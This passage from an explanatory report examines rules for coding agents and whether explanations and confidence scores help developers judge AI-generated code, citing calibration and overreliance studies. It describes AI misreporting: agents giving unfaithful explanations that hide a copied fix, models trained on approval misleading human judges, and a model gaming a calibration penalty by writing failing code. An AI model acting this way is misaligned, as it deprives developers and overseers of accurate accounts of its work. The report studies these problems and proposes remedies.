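One argument for a small set of shared rules is that people can agree on what is clearly unacceptable without agreeing on the best values. Millière develops this idea from Gabriel's work and suggests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as a reasonable start for chatbots. For code, the strongest reason for shared rules is that outsiders can't choose the rules that affect them. A website's customers have no say in its AGENTS.md and will probably never see it, and many projects won't have written one. A model's maker can also test a few shared rules thoroughly, which would be impossible for the private rules of 60,000 projects.

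But a rule that everyone accepts is likely to be vague. Helpfulness and harmlessness already conflict in the clearing script, because the most helpful answer to the developer's request destroys other people's documents. Millière also mainly considers speech, but coding agents can take actions such as deleting files. And if the shared rules come from a few AI companies, they may reflect the priorities of people who work on AI.

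Letting each project choose its own norms leaves the decision to people who know what the folder contains, which country's law applies and what they have promised their customers. They can also change the instruction file the day a contract changes. Most of what developers disagree about, such as naming and the number of comments, affects hardly anyone outside the project, so there is little reason to impose one answer. But a project can also choose to ignore outsiders. Anyone who can edit the code, which may include the agent, can usually edit the instruction file too.

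A reasonable division between shared and project rules would depend on who bears the harm and whether anyone can undo it. A shared rule could forbid agents to permanently destroy outsiders' data unless those people agree or the law requires it. Each project would then decide which folders this covers, how much notice to give and how long to keep deleted files in case of mistakes. By that standard, OpenAI was right to let users waive control of side effects on their own files, but it should have kept control of side effects on other people's files at root level.

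## Can explanations help developers trust code only when they should?

Explanations can help developers trust code only when they should, and the most helpful ones point to a place worth checking or supply evidence that a developer can run. In controlled studies, written explanations of code have raised developers' trust and confidence more reliably than their ability to spot mistakes. Code models usually greatly overestimate how likely their code is to work.

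### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as a developer's belief that a model's code is usually right. Reliance is what the developer does with that code, whether merging it, checking it first, or throwing it away. Reliance is appropriate when the developer accepts good code and rejects bad code.

Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions and 60 are right. A developer would rely on it too much by accepting all 100 and too little by rejecting them all. An explanation helps only if it widens the gap between the share of right suggestions the developer accepts and the share of wrong ones. If it raises both shares by ten points, the developer trusts the tool more but also accepts four more wrong suggestions.

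*Human-AI Experience in Integrated Development Environments* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites evidence that developers overestimate generated code and that they also reject correct code because it is complex or unexplained.

Developers use AI tools much more than they trust them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of more than 49,000 developers, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, but 46% distrusted their accuracy and only 33% trusted it (ADTmag, *Stack Overflow Survey*, 2026). In a November survey reported in *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 44.5% of respondents mostly or completely trusted unmodified AI code, and 89.8% said they always or often verified it. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, so they don't show that trust has risen.

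Developers' checks of AI code can be cursory. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports that only 25% of 116 respondents thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, and that all but one had at some point accepted code with a subtle bug. Careful readers reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53), though people who think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI more when its output is hard to check. A useful explanation would therefore make the code easier to check.

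### What an explanation can consist of

A version of the earlier `median` function might sort the list and return a single middle element, even when the list has an even length and so has two.

The simplest explanation is the model's own description of its code, such as "Sorts the numbers and returns the middle one." The model generates this description the same way it generates code. The description fits the function fairly well, and a reader who pictures a list of five numbers will see nothing wrong.

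An editor can also highlight tokens the model gave a low probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. But a variable name may get a low probability only because many other names would work, and code that fails to handle a case may get a high probability because so many programmers have made the same mistake.

Attribution methods link the output to parts of the prompt. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Usable XAI*, describe a simple one, which removes a word and measures how much less likely the same answer becomes:

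importance of a word = p(answer with the full prompt) − p(answer without that word)

If deleting "median" from the prompt lowers the function's probability from 0.30 to 0.06, the word has an importance of 0.24. Scoring every word this way takes 500 extra runs for a 500-word prompt. The method also treats words as independent, so it can miss a requirement that the prompt states twice, because deleting one mention leaves the other in place. The scores show which words influenced the model but not whether the code is correct, since even the faulty `median` may depend on all the right words.

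ASTxplainer (Palacio et al., 2023) combines a model's token probabilities within each part of a program's syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts nest, such as an expression inside a `return` statement inside a function. A developer can see the model's confidence in a whole condition or loop instead of in a single bracket. Ji and colleagues (2023) drew causal graphs, in which points stand for features of prompts and of the resulting code, and arrows for the estimated effect of one on another. These graphs describe how a model tends to respond across many prompts, so they are probably more useful for improving prompts than for judging one function.

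Researchers can also look inside a model with a probe, a small predictor trained on the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Gros and Devanbu (2025), in *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, had stronger models repair faulty programs with as few changes as possible, then trained probes to predict which lines would change. The probes worked even when they used the internal states of a small model that had not written the code. Such a probe can show where an error is likely, but not why the larger model made it. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) proposes a similar probe that uses an agent's internal state at each action to predict whether the whole task will succeed.

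Finally, the model can supply evidence that a developer can check, such as a test or the proofs described earlier. The test `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` exposes the fault immediately, regardless of how the model produced the code. The review of development environments reports that live programming, where results appear as the developer types, may reduce both overreliance and underreliance by making code easier to check.

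### What "80% sure" should mean

A single confidence figure would be quicker to read than any of these, if developers could believe it. If an assistant marks 100 suggestions as 80% sure and only 60 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of suggestions that are right, and researchers measure it in several ways.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and success, giving larger groups more weight. Here there is one group, with an ECE of 0.20. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 60 right answers miss by 0.2 and the 40 wrong ones by 0.8:

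0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28

Relabelling every suggestion as 60% sure would make the ECE zero, but the labels would be useless for deciding which code to review. The skill score exposes this by comparing a Brier score with the one an assistant gets by always stating the overall success rate, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24:

skill = (0.24 − Brier score) / 0.24

| How the assistant marks 100 suggestions, 60 of them right | ECE | Brier score | Skill |
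|---|---|---|---|
| All at 80% | 0.20 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| All at 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 50 at 90% (45 right) and 50 at 30% (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

With the marks in the last row, a developer who reviewed only the 50 doubtful suggestions would see 35 of the 40 wrong ones.

In *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024) tested three now-old models on writing functions, completing lines and fixing bugs. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 to 0.73. When the tokens in a completed line had an average probability above 90%, the line passed its tests only 52% of the time. The researchers found that such models are well calibrated about the next token, which pretraining teaches them to predict. But a line can still be wrong even when it is a very likely continuation.

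They then tried Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to actual success on past cases. The average ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.03, but much of this improvement was illusory, because where the original confidence contained no information, the curve gave every answer the overall success rate. The best skill score was 0.15. Applying a curve fitted to line completion to whole functions lowered average skill from 0.12 to −1.28. A company would therefore need records of which suggestions worked on its own kind of task.

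Measures designed for code do somewhat better. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) combines token uncertainty with checks of whether the model's outlines of its method agree and whether its programs behave alike when run. Across five models, the chance that a correct program scored as more certain than an incorrect one rose from about 70% to 78%. Methods that need less computation remain weak. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that estimates from a single pass through the model correlate only weakly with correctness, and that small models' stated confidence is unreliable.

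### Can agents judge their own work?

Longer tasks seem harder to judge. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. A second agent running the same model then examined each patch, without running its tests, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Patches that worked | Average estimate |
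|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% |

Newer models have replaced all three, so the exact figures are dated. The reviewers could hardly tell good patches from bad, which was a more basic problem than the high averages. Given one patch that worked and one that failed, they would have rated the working one higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

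Agents that estimated the probability of success before any code existed did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the difference could be due to chance. One possible reason is that seeing a plausible patch reassures agents. In one case, an agent gave a task a 45% chance because the fix required an exact name that it couldn't look up. The agent that saw the finished patch wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

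Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence and sometimes produced a much better explanation. An ordinary reviewer estimated an 85% chance that a small change to a library catalogue would work. The bug-hunting reviewer estimated 25%, because the patch fetched a new field but another function would still omit it from the response. That was a good reason for doubt, since the patch did fail, and a developer can check it in a minute. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates for good and bad patches by almost the same amount, and rescaling the original estimates would have worked better. For the other two models, it lowered estimates more for bad patches, but again the difference wasn't statistically clear.

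Models are also overconfident about security. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked three models how likely their own programs were to be secure. On short tasks, 12% to 15% of GPT-4o mini's programs were secure, but its average stated confidence was about 46 points higher. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the prompt told the model to assume the program worked, while the researchers counted every program that didn't work as insecure.

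When the models repaired known vulnerabilities in whole projects, 70% to 83% of all patches were both insecure and had a stated confidence of at least 80%. This task differs from writing a short function in more than project size, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Still, a company that skipped review for patches with high stated confidence would have accepted most of the insecure ones.

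### Which highlights help?

Highlighting can save effort if it marks the right tokens. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had 30 programmers at a large technology company correct three faulty programs written by Codex, in ten minutes each. Each programmer corrected one program without highlights, one with the model's least probable tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that other programmers had tended to edit. The two kinds of highlighting covered almost the same amount of text.

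| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens others had edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based highlights than with the probability-based ones. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The edit-based highlights influenced what people changed, since programmers without highlights left 54% of the same tokens alone. Several participants found the probability-based highlights distracting, and one ignored them as noise.

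The edit-based highlights were close to a best case because six programmers had already corrected these exact programs, and the researchers highlighted what at least four of them had changed. A real tool has to predict the edits to new code. Gros and Devanbu's probes do this with a skill score of about 0.2 for lines, which is useful but far from perfect.

Good highlights may also encourage people to stop looking for other errors. In one program, changing only the highlighted character passed the supplied tests but left a rare case wrong. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based highlights made that mistake, compared with two of the eleven without highlights. These groups are too small to show a difference.

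*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of what else the model might have written. Where the model considered alternative tokens, a second model judges whether each alternative would matter, and the tool highlights the few important choices. For a line that protects a stored password with SHA-256, the tool might offer `scrypt` instead and explain that `scrypt` makes guessing attacks harder.

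Eighteen programmers, 16 of them students, used both HiLDe and an ordinary assistant on tasks likely to produce vulnerabilities. They wrote significantly less vulnerable code with HiLDe, although most had little security training. The study can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the alternatives. But the combination plausibly improves on a confidence score, because it shows developers what would change and lets them choose.

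### Do written explanations reveal mistakes?

Most explanations that developers see are ordinary prose, and the evidence on these is discouraging. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) describes an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each participant saw a correct function and a model-written automatic check of the function's results, and decided whether the check was right.

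For example, one function returned the values that two lists have in common, each listed once. A faulty check required the function to keep duplicates from the first list. For `[1, 1, 2]` and `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returned `[1]`, but the check required `[1, 1]`. Only 10% of the participants who saw this check recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct check for the same function accepted it.

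Overall, participants accepted 74% of the correct checks and 51% of the incorrect ones. They were equally confident about both, at around 4 out of 5. Experience with Python, with such checks or with AI tools made no measurable difference.

Most of the checks came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The researchers had predicted that comments would help, but even comments that described the check exactly gave no significant improvement, and participants spent about 20 seconds longer on them. Participants did worst when the comment left out a condition, answering correctly 54% of the time, compared with 63% when there was no comment. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference between incomplete and exact comments was. Participants' confidence nevertheless rose from 3.99 to 4.25 with incomplete comments.

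A comment that accurately describes a faulty check only restates the mistake in words, so the reader still has to notice it. None of the comments warned that anything might be wrong. The experiment therefore shows the limits of explanations that describe code, but doesn't test explanations that criticise it.

Explanations can also raise trust in a tool without making it more accurate. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) showed 34 programmers nine pull requests with advice from GPT-4o on whether to accept them. The advice was either a bare recommendation, a recommendation with reasons, or a recommendation with reasons and detailed explanations attached to the relevant lines. Average trust rose from 3.41 out of 5 with the bare recommendation to 3.77 with reasons and 3.99 with full explanations. Only the difference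 between the lowest and highest figures was statistically clear.

All three versions gave the same recommendations, but people who saw full explanations agreed more strongly that they could count on the system "to be correct all the time".

Participants followed the advice most often, 89% of the time, when they saw reasons without the detailed explanations. Gao and colleagues suggest that more detail may have led people to question the advice. A fault in the random assignment spread the versions unevenly across the pull requests, so small differences are hard to interpret. A higher agreement rate also isn't necessarily better, because following bad advice counts as agreement.

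*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment outside programming in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources had a more balanced effect. For code, the nearest equivalents of such sources are a link to a library's documentation and a test that the developer can run. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* cites another approach, making people work on the problem before they see the AI's answer. This reduces excessive reliance but takes more effort, so busy developers may well turn it off.

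### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

An explanation of code is faithful if it reports how the code was actually produced. An explanation can describe the code accurately without being faithful. Suppose an agent finds the published fix for a bug, copies it, and writes, "The crash came from an unchecked index, so I added a bounds check." Both statements may be true, but the explanation omits that the agent found and copied the fix. A developer who believes it will expect the agent to do equally well on a bug that nobody has fixed.

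*Between the Commits* (2026) examined Claude's statements about a project whose code Claude had written entirely. The statements were accurate 94% of the time when Claude reported or verified a fact, 91% when it explained how existing code worked, and 79% when it proposed a design fix. About one response in four or five contained at least one inaccuracy. These figures come from a single project, but they suggest that developers should be more sceptical of proposed fixes than of descriptions of existing code.

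Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the cause it gives and checking whether the output changes. If a model's explanation for choosing a library is that the project already uses it, they can remove the library from the project and run the request again. If the model still chooses that library, the stated reason wasn't necessary for the choice.

In a related test, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only about a quarter of these cases. The questions were mostly not about code, but a coding agent could similarly copy a fix and not mention that in its explanation.

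Gao and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by having GPT-4o write its reasons before its recommendation. This order meant the recommendation could depend on the reasons but, as they acknowledge, didn't guarantee that it did. The problem gets worse as models solve more of a task without writing out their reasoning, because developers have fewer intermediate steps to compare with the final explanation and the model has to reconstruct more of its account afterwards.

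An explanation's faithfulness often matters less than it seems when a developer is deciding whether to merge a patch, because a failing test is good evidence even if the model invented its account of the patch. Faithfulness matters much more when the developer uses the explanation to predict what an agent will do next or to find out whether it cheated. For those purposes, a log of the commands the agent ran is better evidence than its summary.

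### Explanations in training

Explanations might improve preference data by showing judges what they would otherwise miss. The developers who compared programs for Liu and colleagues usually missed the vulnerability and recorded a tie. For a password-reset page, the explanation could read, "Change the number in the link and you can reset somebody else's password." A judge could try this and then record a useful label instead of a tie.

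The judge has to be able to test the note. Kaddour's results suggest that a critic can lower its ratings of good and bad code alike, and judges who trusted it without checking would record the critic's assessment instead of their own. Trainers could guard against this by asking some people to judge the same pairs without the notes, then checking both sets of labels against real attacks.

Rewarding explanations directly is riskier. Models trained on approval can already mislead human judges about code, and explanations give them another way to do so. Suppose a program is wrong, and reviewers approve it 60% of the time after a vague explanation but 20% after a candid one. Rewarding approval then favours the vague explanation. Rewarding reviewers' confidence might do the same, since incomplete comments made people more confident in Kaufman and Murali's experiment.

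Trainers could instead reward an explanation when the reviewer's verdict matches the result of hidden tests. Reviewers would be right 40% of the time after reading the vague explanation and 80% of the time after reading the candid one, so the candid explanation would be rewarded more often.

For numerical confidence there is a neater solution. If a model's true chance of success is q and it states p, its average Brier score is

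q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The expected Brier score is lowest when the stated chance that the code works equals the true chance. If the true chance is 60%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.28 and stating 60% gives 0.24, so a model penalized by its Brier score does best by stating the true chance. Kaddour and colleagues cite work from 2025 that adds calibration rewards of this general kind to reinforcement learning. The penalty has to be combined with a reward for working code, because otherwise a model could avoid it completely by writing code that is certain to fail and stating 0%.

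Prose has no equivalent formula, and a reward based on hidden tests covers only what the tests check. An explanation that reassured reviewers about the guessable reset link would still score well if no hidden test changed the account number.
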